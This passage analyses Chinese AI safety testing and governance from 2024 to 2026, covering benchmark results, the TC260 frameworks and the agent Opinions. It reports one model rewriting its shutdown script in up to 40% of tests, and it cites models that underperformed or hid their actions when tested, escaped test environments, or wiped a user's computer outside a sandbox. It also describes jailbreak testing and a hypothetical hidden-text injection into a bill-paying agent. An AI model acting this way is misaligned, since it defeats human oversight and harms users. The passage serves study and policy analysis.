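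The individual benchmarks give a better picture of the typical model. One tests models against 31 jailbreak methods and scores their resistance out of 100. Only 40% of the models scored above 80, and 20% scored below 60. The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic had the best defences, and their GPT and Claude models were the only families that always scored above 80. But Concordia also found that loss-of-control risk had risen sharply in Grok, made by the American company xAI, while risks in the other three areas had risen and then fallen in DeepSeek and Qwen models.

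Loss of control is harder to measure, because testers can't let a model escape to study the result. Concordia partly uses honesty as an indicator of this risk, since a model that lies about what it has done is harder to supervise. On an honesty benchmark, four models scored above 80, and 30% of models scored below 50.

Concordia AI reported that by May 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Training probably explains part of the difference. A developer can collect thousands of requests for malware or poison and teach a model to refuse them, but it is much less clear which examples would teach a model to be honest when a lie would help it finish a task. Chinese rules also reward training models to refuse, because the filing tests count refusals. But the rules can't be the main cause if models from other countries show the same pattern.

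In August Concordia reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold, far more than the 17% to 50% of the previous year, and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, so some of the increase could come from the new method unless it rescored the older models. A rise is believable, because the British and American tests of Kimi K3 that summer also found it clearly better at hacking than GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open model at such tasks.

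### DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without guardrails

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to test its model V4 Pro in 2026. According to Concordia's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings, and the two agreed on the payment in advance. These are good terms, although a tester that hopes for more customers still has some incentive to be lenient.

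V4 Pro could help people find and exploit weaknesses in software, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It did better than human experts or other human baselines in several biological tests. Its dangerous capabilities were lower than those of the leading open and closed models in all five areas tested, which included manipulation. Concordia compared it with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT 5.6 Sol, but Moonshot and OpenAI had released newer models by the time Concordia published.

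Concordia then attacked the safeguards with jailbreaks that it adapted to the model's responses, and safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails, which are separate programs that check requests and answers, raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points and helped most in biology.

In the most direct test of human control, V4 Pro sometimes rewrote the shutdown script to avoid being switched off. It did so in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. An operator could still cut the power, but a company that relies on such a script might learn too late that it no longer works.

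Concordia warns that the shutdown figures may not reflect the model's usual behaviour, because the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. It might have behaved better than usual because it expected to be watched, or worse because it treated the situation as a game. The 40% figure shows that the model can sabotage a shutdown script and sometimes does, but not how often it would do so in an ordinary office.

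### Why one model can score 40 or 73.5

The testers have different interests, and they put models under very different amounts of pressure.

| Test | Tester's interest | Attack or task | Are models or families named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT, July 2025 | Its ministry promotes Chinese industry, and it needs companies to take part | Coding safety | Not in the grades |
| CAISI on DeepSeek, 2025 | Its department promotes American business | A common jailbreak, and hidden instructions to agents | Yes |
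| Concordia AI's monitor, 2025 | It also advises developers and governments | 31 jailbreak methods and other public benchmarks | Yes |
| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3, 2026 | Their governments worry about cyberattacks | Hacking tasks | Yes |
| Concordia AI on DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | DeepSeek was the customer | Jailbreaks adapted to the model | Yes |

The American interest goes beyond security. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese models with the cheap Huawei equipment that Congress later paid to remove from American networks, and its first recommendation was to build an American alternative. It also warned that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. This is partly true, since a backdoor is designed to escape tests, but a politician who starts from that position has reason to trust only bad results for Chinese models.

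Although CAISI has an interest in the outcome, its jailbreak result for DeepSeek agrees with Concordia's finding a few weeks later that only GPT and Claude models resisted jailbreaks consistently. The two testers are in different countries and used different attacks, so their results together are stronger evidence than either alone.

CAISI's and Concordia's capability scores agree much less. Both used Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. CAISI gave GPT-5 a score of 73.5, but the top score in Concordia's report for the third quarter of 2025 was 40.0, even though its platform also covered GPT-5. The testers may have given the models different tools or numbers of attempts, or GPT-5 may have refused some of Concordia's tasks. CAISI gave DeepSeek V3.1 a score of 40.0, which equals Concordia's top score but is 33.5 points below CAISI's score for GPT-5. Comparing scores across the two reports would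 therefore wrongly suggest that DeepSeek had caught up with the best American model.

Comparisons are most reliable within one test, where every model gets the same tools and faces the same attacks. Even then, results can depend on how testers access a model. The developer's own service may add guardrails, while a downloaded copy has only the safeguards it learned in training. When Concordia ran the shutdown test on V4 Pro, results from the service and the downloaded copy differed by a factor of more than three.

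### Open weights and the limits of control

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot all publish the weights of major models. A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, suspend accounts, fix a safeguard or withdraw the model. UK AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights. Users can also remove the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning the model.

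Concordia found in its 2025 report that open and closed models were about equally safe, except in biology, where open models did notably worse. This fairly describes the models as their developers released them, and average safety matters to ordinary users. The finding is less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker will choose the least protected version, and someone who wants to build a weapon is also the most likely to download a model and remove its refusals.

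CAICT raised the same problem in its 2025 report, writing that criminals had spread tools such as KawaiiGPT, a chatbot for would-be hackers, on the code-sharing site GitHub, and that a user could set one up in under five minutes. But security analysts cited by ChinAI found KawaiiGPT technically underwhelming. Such tools have been weak partly because the freely available models behind them were weak, but those models are improving.

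The Chinese government has reasons to accept the risk. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes support for open models as a response to China's shortage of computing power that also helps Chinese chipmakers. The House committee sees that support as a deliberate strategy to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. Both accounts could be right, and in both, open weights strengthen China's position but leave Chinese developers with less control over their models.

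Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* concludes from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider open distribution of these models an unacceptable risk. That is the natural reading, but officials may also have lacked a good way to judge the risk. The legal scholars Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, whose work AI Safety in China summarises, argue that China has no adequate system for assessing the risks of open models or tracking where they spread. They propose a permanent centre to set common methods and standards for evaluating these risks.

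Cheung and Wang expect a system with three levels. Developers could release basic models freely, the most advanced models would need a security review, and the most sensitive would stay inside China. The right time to review a model is before release, because officials cannot recall it afterwards. The review would have to include attacks on the weights themselves, because testing through a service with added safeguards would miss the version that most worries the reviewers.

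### Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing the lessons

Before publishing the weights of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to make the model safer by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The model came out in October 2026. This kind of safeguard has an advantage over refusals, because a user who gets past a model's refusals still can't extract information the model never learned.

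Later tests showed that the model could still hack well, probably because hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming skill. A model that can find bugs to repair them can also find them for an attacker to exploit. Removing enough material to prevent attacks might also make the model bad at programming, and therefore hard for Moonshot to sell. The method may work better for subjects that overlap less with everyday tasks, such as how to make a particular toxin.

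British testers reported on 8 December 2026 that the published model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a model from June to which Anthropic restricts access (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Kimi completed the attack on the first network in three of ten attempts and Mythos in two (Martin, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, 2026). Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better at this attack, since three successes are compatible with a true success rate of anything from about 7% to 65%.

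Kimi also completed a harder version of that network once, which Mythos failed to do. Neither model completed the most difficult network. These networks again had no active defenders. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42.

Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the hacking tasks, so the testers did not need a jailbreak. Moonshot had reduced what the model knew about attacks without making sure it would refuse to carry them out. Refusals would have stopped some casual users, though they would have been easy to remove from a downloaded copy. A more determined user can also train a copy on the kind of material Moonshot left out.

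The British institute estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In December it found that the gap had broadly held. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match the abilities of today's best closed ones in 2027. That lag is roughly how long defenders of hospitals or power companies have to repair their systems before attackers can run such a model on computers that no developer or regulator can switch off.

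## Loss of control and AI agents in the policy documents of 2024 to 2026

TC260 has listed loss of control among the risks of AI since September 2024, when it published its AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's guidance. It has issued a new version every September since. The framework is the fullest official Chinese list of AI risks and possible responses.

The AI Security Governance Framework is not binding. The law firm Haynes Boone described the 2024 version as non-binding guidance in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*. The state broadcaster CCTV made the same point about the 2026 version in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("News 1+1: AI safety governance gets another upgrade"). The CAC cannot fine a company for ignoring the framework, but it can turn parts of it into binding standards and rules.

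### Which remedy goes with which risk

In each version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, TC260 describes the risks, proposes technical countermeasures and wider policies, and then advises developers, providers and users. Version 1.0 (2024) ends with a table that pairs every risk with a countermeasure.

| Risk | Countermeasure in version 1.0 | Main changes in 2.0 (2025) and 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
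| Weak robustness | Secure development standards | 3.0 adds attacks on the sensors of robots |
| Poor explainability | Clearer explanations, more research | 3.0 describes the problem almost as before |
| Misuse | Limits on services, tracing of end use | 2.0 says more about weapons, 3.0 about cyberattacks |
| Open models | Protection against inherited flaws | 2.0 adds malicious retraining, 3.0 adds safeguards that users can remove |
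| Loss of control | Emergency measures in key sectors | 2.0 adds circuit breakers, 3.0 describes actual incidents |

To address weak robustness, TC260 asks for secure development standards, from design to maintenance, that remove as many flaws as possible and "enhance robustness". It gives the same remedy for adversarial attacks, bias, unreliable output and stolen or altered models. The remedy does not specify which defence to use when, for example, stickers on a stop sign cause a classifier to misread it, or how large a change the classifier should withstand.

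Version 1.0 also contains more practical advice. Developers should find out how much outside interference a product tolerates and tell providers and users. Providers should keep a minimum level of service running through a fault or an attack. TC260 doesn't specify that minimum, so a company can set it at the level its product already meets.

The countermeasure for explainability mostly restates the goal, which is that developers should clearly explain a system's internal structure, reasoning and results. Nobody can yet do this fully for a large neural network. TC260 seems to recognise this, because it also calls for research on explainability in terms close to those of NSFC's programme. It connects explainability to human control, because people struggle to correct a mistake, or find out who is responsible for it, when they can't follow how the system made it.

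Two years later, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has nearly the same passages on these two problems, but its section on robots adds new material on robustness. An attacker can cause a robot to make errors by jamming its sensors or showing it an adversarial example, and a blocked view or a sudden change of light can cause similar errors. The robot may then injure someone. Jin and colleagues found that most mathematical work on robustness neglects these conditions.

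Some of the remedies for misuse do not fit the risk. TC260 warns in version 1.0 that criminals could use AI to find weaknesses in software and write malicious code. Its countermeasure for this risk is a mechanism to stop people from tampering with the model, which does little to protect others from an attacker who uses the model.

TC260 proposes better measures against the misuse of AI for weapons. It recommends that providers remove easily abused features and trace who uses a system for dangerous purposes, and that developers keep sensitive material about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of the training data. Sheehan and Singer report that in version 2.0, TC260 added that terrorists might get such knowledge through models that retrieve documents while they answer. Cleaning the training data is a weak defence against that, because these models can look up information they never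 learned.

### Open models, from remedy to risk

In 2024 TC260 treated open source mainly as a benefit. It wanted developers to share AI technology on open-source terms and build chips and software together, so that China would be less exposed to foreign export restrictions. The closest it came to warning about open models was a passage on how flaws in a foundation model spread to the products built on it.

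Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. In it, TC260 warned that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. But its only remedy was to assess more carefully how flaws spread from one model to another, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Such assessments would help a hospital that unknowingly builds on a faulty model, but they wouldn't protect anyone from a criminal who has deliberately made a model harmful.

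In version 3.0, TC260 states more precisely that users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. In the same paragraph, it criticises closed models because their developers alone decide on the safeguards, which outsiders can hardly audit and users cannot adjust.

Both criticisms are fair, but open models are harder to keep under human control, because a regulator can order a company to let inspectors examine a closed model but cannot recall an open one. Treating the two criticisms as equal is convenient for a government whose leading developers publish their weights.

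### Loss of control moves up the list

Version 1.0 lists loss of control last among its risks, under ethics. TC260 describes it as a future risk in which AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take control from humans. The paired countermeasure is to equip AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and other key sectors with emergency controls.

Emergency controls make sense for a hospital system that starts giving the wrong doses, but they would do much less against a system that had already copied itself to computers elsewhere. TC260's advice to users in key sectors is more useful because it would make a hospital less dependent on the system. TC260 advises these users to record when staff reject an AI system's decision, study the disagreements, and be able to switch quickly to people or older methods.

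In version 2.0, TC260 went further and imagined a sudden leap in intelligence before an AI system began to seek resources and power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report. TC260 also added a fifth principle, on trusted use and preventing loss of control, to the four in version 1.0. According to an expert commentary on the CAC's website, the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

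The new countermeasures were "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. A circuit breaker automatically stops a system that crosses a limit. It could, for example, halt an agent that deletes more than a hundred files a minute. One-click control lets a person stop the system manually. TC260 also wanted humans to keep the final decision at critical stages.

Either kind of switch works only if the AI system can't access it. In Concordia AI's tests, DeepSeek's V4 Pro sometimes rewrote the script that was supposed to shut it down. A switch on a separate machine, with a password the agent never sees, protects the operator much better than one in a file the agent can edit.

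By 2026 TC260 was describing incidents as well as possible risks. Version 3.0 lists "behaviour that departs from expectations" among the risks inherent in models, which it covers first. TC260 cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, and of models that deliberately underperformed or hid their actions when they recognised a test. Other models broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes AI systems harder to control and interrupt, and makes safety test results harder to trust.

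TC260's doubt about test results also applies to model filing, which relies on tests before launch. This matters more for an agent that might misuse a password once in ten thousand tasks than for banned political content, which inspectors can keep checking for with ordinary questions after launch.

TC260 also writes in the preface that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that people should watch whether it will develop beyond their ability to predict and control it. It calls for research on internationally agreed rules for catastrophic risks.

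### Four ways for an agent to go wrong

In 2026, TC260 published a separate report on threats from agents. In version 3.0 of the framework, it gives agents their own section and an appendix of about nine pages on managing their risks. When CCTV News asked why, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng answered that an agent's actions in the virtual world can now affect the physical one.

TC260 sorts the risks of agents into four groups, which an agent that books business trips can illustrate:

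- **Identity and permissions.** Somebody steals the agent's login, or the company has given it access to the whole payroll when it needs only the travel budget.
- **Reasoning and planning.** The agent takes "the cheapest flight" literally and books one with a 20-hour stopover.
- **Tools.** A booking service that the agent relies on returns false prices.
- **Memory.** An attacker plants a note that the employee always stays at a certain hotel, and the agent follows it for months.

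Only the second of these is mainly a fault in the agent's own judgement. Ordinary computer security, such as giving the agent fewer permissions, can do a lot about the other three. It can also limit the damage from bad judgement, for example by capping the agent's spending at 2,000 yuan.

TC260 covers autonomous cyberattacks separately. An agent with a legitimate task may decide that breaking into another system is the best way to complete it. A safeguard that screens for malicious requests would miss this attack because nobody requested it.

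### What has become a standard

Sheehan and Singer compare the framework with the risk management guidance of the American standards institute, NIST, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. TC260 published a draft plan for the standards it would need in January 2025, only four months after version 1.0.

Labelling went furthest. In version 1.0, TC260 called for visible and hidden labels on AI output, and a mandatory standard for them was in force within a year. Other items are less advanced:

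| Item in the framework | What followed | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Visible and hidden labels | National standard GB 45438-2025 | Yes |
| Grading of AI systems by risk | TC260 began recruiting drafters for a standard in September 2025 | Not so far |
| Emergency response | Guidelines from a standards body in 2025 | No |
| Safe use of AI in particular sectors | Draft practice guide of January 2026 | No |
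| Circuit breakers and one-click control | No known standard | No |

Regulators could use the grading standard to decide which systems need strict treatment. In version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, TC260 proposed five levels, based on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how many use it. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the grading principles as one of the main changes. A weak chatbot with 100 million users and a very capable agent with 50 users might end up at the same level for different reasons, and it would make little sense to give them the same safeguards.

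TC260 wrote the January 2026 draft guide with some of the organisations that would use it, including two of the largest state banks and the data centres of the health and transport authorities. A bank, for example, knows better than a standards committee which of its systems can move money. Involving these organisations fits the plan for regulators in each sector to adapt the general principles.

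Practical guidance on a broad risk can cover only part of it. The 2025 emergency response guidelines, which *AI Safety in China #23* covers, barely mention the risks of the most advanced models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* found that the first national standards on AI security also barely mention these risks and focus on current harms.

Part of the explanation is technical. A standard for circuit breakers would be hard to write well because there is no accepted test of whether an operator could stop a system that was trying to avoid being stopped, whereas an inspector can easily check whether a video has a label. The other part is political. Sheehan and Singer note that control over sensitive content has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules, and they expect this to continue.

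Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argued in 2025 that the CAC was using the yearly updates to keep its influence without rushing out new binding rules. The framework can still affect companies. Wen told CCTV that regulators can use it as a standard for judging companies, and that customers may trust a company more for following it.

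Officials admit that they lack some of the tests they need. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What version 3.0 of the framework focuses on"), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said that China urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails. Li Yangchun, of a research institute that helped draft version 3.0, described a system in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators make spot checks.

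### The Opinions on agents

On 8 May 2026, the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency) and the industry ministry issued the Implementation Opinions on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* contains a full translation.

The three agencies define an agent as an intelligent system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and execute autonomously. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, prints the Chinese definition beside a closely matching English one. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent under this definition because it doesn't execute anything, but one that can also send emails and remember earlier conversations probably is. The agencies don't say how much autonomy a system needs, which is tolerable in a policy document but would cause disputes in a law.

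English-language accounts give different impressions of whether the Opinions bind companies. According to The Straits Times, the Opinions "require" developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls them implementation guidelines.

The official text supports the weaker reading. It has no effective date and no penalties, whereas the measures on companion services from a month earlier have both. The passage on detecting and blocking improper behaviour calls for the development of security tools but sets no deadline or test for companies. Much of the rest lists things to study, explore, encourage or support, and the agencies promise only to coordinate the work and monitor progress. The Opinions have therefore guided officials since 8 May 2026,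 but they do not by themselves place any enforceable duty on companies. A company that offers an agent to the public must still obey the older rules, including the 2023 Measures if the agent generates content.

The Opinions are also largely about growth. Of the 38 numbered items, 19 describe uses for agents, from power grids to courts, and 10 are about safety and governance. The State Council wants more than 70% adoption of agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027, and the CAC presented the Opinions as a way to carry out that policy.

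### Who decides, and in which sectors

Item 6 matters most for human control. It divides decisions into three kinds: those that only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's authorization, and those it may make alone. Users keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous decisions and to make the final decision, and an agent may not go beyond what the user has authorized.

The agencies do not say which decisions belong in which group. They want clear boundaries, but each company has to set its own until a standard does.

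Under Item 11, the CAC and the responsible regulator are to decide where companies may use agents in sensitive sectors and key industries, and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the agencies mostly rely on self-assessment, reporting, platforms and industry self-regulation.

The agencies don't list the sensitive sectors, but these probably include healthcare, transport, media and public security, because another item supports mandatory standards for agents in those fields. The inclusion of media suggests an aim of political control, since an agent that writes news is unlikely to injure anyone. The agencies also want agents to follow mainstream values, and they propose agents for "public opinion guidance". Their support for Chinese open-source communities and for agents that run on open-source chips and operating systems shows an aim of national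 control.

Product recalls would be hard to carry out for agents that customers have built from downloaded models, because the model's developer may not know the agents exist.

### An agent pays the electricity bill

The agencies mention bill payment as something agents could make easier. Suppose a user in Chengdu tells the agent on her phone to take care of her electricity bill every month. The Opinions don't say how to divide up this task, but a sensible company might do it like this:

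| Step | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Opening the bill, checking the due date and comparing it with last month's | The agent alone |
| Paying the usual supplier up to 400 yuan a month | The agent, with the user's authorization |
| Paying more than 400 yuan, or paying someone new | The user, each time |
| Borrowing money to pay, or raising the limit | Only the user |

In June the bill is 286 yuan. The agent pays it and tells the user how much it paid, to whom and from which account, which satisfies her right to know. In July she runs the air conditioning day and night and the bill rises to 520 yuan, so the agent has to stop and ask her.

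The right to make the final decision is harder to protect. If the user learns of a payment only after the agent has made it, she may have to ask the supplier for a refund. A company could solve this by having the agent announce each payment a day in advance, so that she can cancel it. If a bill is due in two weeks, waiting a day won't make the payment late.

Suppose a fraudster emails a convincing bill for 290 yuan with a different account number, and uses hidden text to tell the agent that the supplier has changed banks. The limit doesn't help because the amount is below it. The rule about new payees helps only if something other than the agent enforces it, because a model misled by the hidden text may also treat the new account as the usual supplier's.

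Hu Naying, a deputy director responsible for safety governance at CAICT's AI institute, wrote in an October 2026 article for Xinhua that telling a model not to exceed its authority cannot replace control over its permissions. For operations involving money, important data or production equipment, she wants both human confirmation and an outside check. In the example, the payment service would compare the account number with the supplier's real one and refuse to send money to a new account until the user confirmed it.

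Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million users each receive one fake bill a year and the agent believes one in 200. Then 5,000 users lose money. If the payment service asks users to confirm every new recipient account, and they carelessly approve one fake in ten, the number falls to 500. But if the agent also asks them to confirm every routine step, they will get used to tapping "yes". If they then approve half of the fakes, 2,500 lose money. A company that wants users to keep real control therefore has to ask them rarely, and only about important decisions.

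If the money is lost anyway, the user may want to recover it from the agent's provider. Yablonskaya (2026) explains in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that the Supreme People's Court has adopted a fault-based approach for software that uses generative AI, so a provider is liable for a loss only if it was at fault. According to official commentary, developers and providers owe more care when a system is more autonomous. The user in Chengdu would have a stronger case if the company had let its agent pay new accounts without any outside check.

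It is also unclear whether this agent belongs to a sensitive sector. Paying a household bill is an everyday task, but it moves money, and finance is one of China's most closely regulated industries. The CAC and the financial regulators could decide either way under item 11.

### How seriously officials take the risk

In 2025 the state's experts disagreed on how urgent loss of control was. CAICT reportedly ranked it as a medium-to-low priority. In the preface to its annual report on AI safety governance, CAICT was more concerned that defences were still at an exploratory stage and that AI systems had become harder to test. But a report for the World Internet Conference, a forum that the CAC organises, warned of risks to "even human survival", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The report's roughly 40 Chinese and foreign contributors discussed loss of control as AI approaches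 superintelligence.

A low ranking was defensible at the time. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts think the most alarming scenarios assume an agent with unlimited resources and permissions. They argue that in practice people can limit an agent's computing power, credit and access, and can switch it off.

This is a good argument about a well-run system, but it is weaker as a prediction because people configure systems badly and agents sometimes find the gaps. Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua University, gave an example at a computing conference that China Youth Daily reported on in October 2026. A student had told an agent to reproduce a software flaw inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for risky experiments. The agent tried it on the student's work computer instead and wiped all the data. Its resources and permissions were limited, but it still had access to a computer it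 should not have been able to reach.

Hu's article suggests that CAICT has become more worried. CAICT researchers repeated some of the reported incidents and found that certain frontier models, under particular test conditions, exceeded their authority and attacked real systems. Hu cautions that testers had sometimes switched off the protections that ordinary users have, and that deceptive behaviour does not show that a model has human intentions. She concludes that the incidents do not prove a general loss of control, but that safeguards are falling behind what models can do.

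Other experts at the conference worried more about attackers than about the agents themselves. Wei Tao, Ant Group's chief technology security officer, called agents clever but naive and said people could mislead them very easily. He also pointed out that people control agents mainly through ordinary language, which is too ambiguous to set exact limits. "Clean up my files", for example, may or may not include permission to delete them.

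One speaker proposed that AI systems be allowed to plan, improve themselves, and use resources and tools, but not to rewrite their ultimate goals, approve their own improvements, acquire more resources, or widen their own permissions. These four limits are clearer than "always under human control", and engineers could enforce the ones on resources and permissions today. It is much harder to tell whether a model has changed its goals, since this would require explainability research that is still at an early stage.

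In November 2026, an essay in the Party journal *Qiushi* on the practical challenges of global AI governance warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It also warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on such risks in an outlet that authoritative.

### Growing concern, few duties

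The official record since 2024 supports the view that concern is growing. Earlier documents put loss of control at the end of a list and treated it as a future risk, while later ones raise it in their early pages and treat it as a present risk. Discussion of it has also spread from a technical committee to the Party's main journal and Xi's speeches. Senior officials have raised AI risk abroad as well. One of the seven highest-ranking leaders warned against unrestrained AI competition at Davos in early 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*.

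A sceptic could answer that strong language is easy to use and sometimes useful. When the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for stronger AI security in September 2026, his examples were American models that could threaten Chinese infrastructure. The Global Times, a state newspaper, dismissed a call by the American company Anthropic to slow AI development as a "Cold War" tactic. China can present itself as responsible in international talks without slowing its own companies, and warnings about foreign models support its case for technological independence.

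Diplomacy is only part of the explanation. Sheehan and Singer consider the framework mainly a domestic document, because TC260 releases it during China's cybersecurity week and uses it to plan Chinese standards. Officials also have a practical reason to worry about Chinese models. The Straits Times reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the limits of a British test environment in August 2026.

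The sceptic has a stronger case about duties, because the incidents described in version 3.0 happened while developers and researchers were testing models. The 2023 Measures do not cover models that the public cannot use.

Hu's proposals would close much of this gap. She wants risk management to cover research and testing as well as public services, with clear responsibility for dangerous experiments and a system for reporting incidents. Highly autonomous models would need independent tests before release, and again after a major update or whenever they gain new tools or wider permissions. She also asks for a cycle of testing, correction and retesting, so that safety requirements do not "stay on paper".

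Some of this could come through standards, and some would probably need the AI legislation that officials have promised. Mandatory independent testing before release would be the clearest sign that concern about loss of control had become a duty for companies, because it would take them time and might stop a launch. It would also require accepted tests, which China, like other countries, does not yet have.

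## How far the centre directs Chinese AI regulation

In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) looked for the origin of each requirement in China's first two sets of binding AI rules, on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis. He found that Xi and other top leaders sometimes set priorities, but that mid-level officials, scholars, journalists and companies did more to shape the rules. People outside China often assume instead that the country's leaders decide on AI rules and ministries write them down.

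Sheehan describes four layers of policymaking. Events in the economy and society create a problem, and Xi's priorities and Party ideology influence how officials see it. Scholars, think tanks and companies then argue about what to do, and ministries and Party bodies write the text. He calls this a funnel, though ideas often return to an earlier layer.

### How a magazine article led to Article 20

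Article 20 of the 2022 Provisions, which protects couriers' pay and rest, is a good test of this account because the CAC had no obvious interest in the subject. By 2020 about 6 million people delivered food in China, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, had 98% of the market. Their algorithms set each trip's route, delivery time and pay. The companies competed by cutting delivery times, and couriers ran red lights to keep up. Chinese sociologists had studied these couriers for years, drawing partly on American research.

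In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* used their work in a long investigation, "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System". One courier in the article saw a bus kill another rider and drove on because his own order was late. The investigation caused a public outcry. Ele.me let customers choose to wait five more minutes and Meituan added eight minutes of flexible time, but many commentators complained that this only moved the burden to customers.

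In July 2021 the State Council called on platforms to improve their delivery algorithms, and seven agencies told them to use a "moderate algorithm" instead of "the strictest algorithm". The CAC's draft of the Provisions followed in August, eleven months after the article, and included a clause on workers. Advisers who had helped with the draft told Sheehan that the article and the outcry were the reason for it.

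Their testimony is good evidence for this clause, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. Xi was promoting "common prosperity", a campaign to narrow the wealth gap, which an exposé of rich technology companies suited, and *Renwu* belongs to a state-owned publisher. But police often detained couriers who led strikes over the same conditions. People outside the government can influence a rule, but the authorities limit who may try and how.

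Companies influence the rules too. In May 2020 the research institute of Tencent, the company behind WeChat, proposed "deep synthesis" as a neutral replacement for "deepfake". State media had never used the term before, and the CAC adopted it in its draft rules of January 2022. Tencent may have regretted this, because the term covered all AI-generated content and so did the rules, whereas officials had been worried mainly about swapped faces. Sheehan could not establish how the term got into the draft, or whether the CAC had planned such a wide scope anyway.

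The CAC may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation and asks some of them to write parts of it. The draft goes to the CAC's other bureaus, then to other ministries, the public, and the ministries again. Each ministry can ask for something in return for its signature. The final Provisions on recommendation algorithms included a new ban on using algorithms for unfair competition, most likely because the market regulator, a new co-signatory, wanted it.

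### Where the Party led

The core of the same Provisions came from the Party. By 2016 ByteDance's Toutiao, which used an algorithm to choose articles for each reader, was China's most popular news app. That December the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief and should not teach its users values. Within days the Party's main newspaper, the *People's Daily*, replied that algorithms made editors-in-chief even more necessary.

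The newspaper attacked Toutiao again in 2017, and the CAC's Beijing office summoned its managers. They replaced the app's default channel for social news with one promoting the Party's "new era". In April 2018 the CAC made app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance app. Later rules address the same complaint by requiring platforms to promote mainstream values and let staff overrule trending lists. Before algorithms selected stories, the Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for what went on the front page.

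The CAC's structure made it easier to turn this complaint into law. The CAC is both a Party body and a government agency ("one organization with two nameplates"), and the people who carry out the Party's policy on online content also draft the regulations. Officials in a separate ministry might have objected that a demand from the Party was impractical.

Even so, an instruction from the top may have started lower down. In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee put recommendation algorithms and deepfakes on a long list of subjects for new rules. Sheehan considers this a success for the CAC rather than an order to it, because the CAC had spent three years establishing itself as the regulator for both and had got them onto the leadership's agenda.

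The same doubt applies to the Politburo's study session on AI in April 2025. According to AI Safety in China, the official summary referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI, a first for the Chinese government, and was unusually specific in calling for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. TC260 published guidelines on emergency response five months later, but it had already recommended emergency measures in its 2024 framework, so Xi may have been endorsing the committee's idea.

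Zheng Nanning, the lecturer at the session, is a computer vision expert who has rarely discussed large models in public. Xi did not name a particular technology, so officials had to work out which systems to regulate and how.

The centre directs AI regulation, but loosely. It can make a subject urgent and punish a company that defies it, as it punished ByteDance. But committee drafts and law professors' articles are a better guide to what next year's rules will require than Xi's speeches are.

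### A safety institute without staff

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. China did not present a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), until February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs the events in between from dozens of interviews and a survey of Chinese documents.

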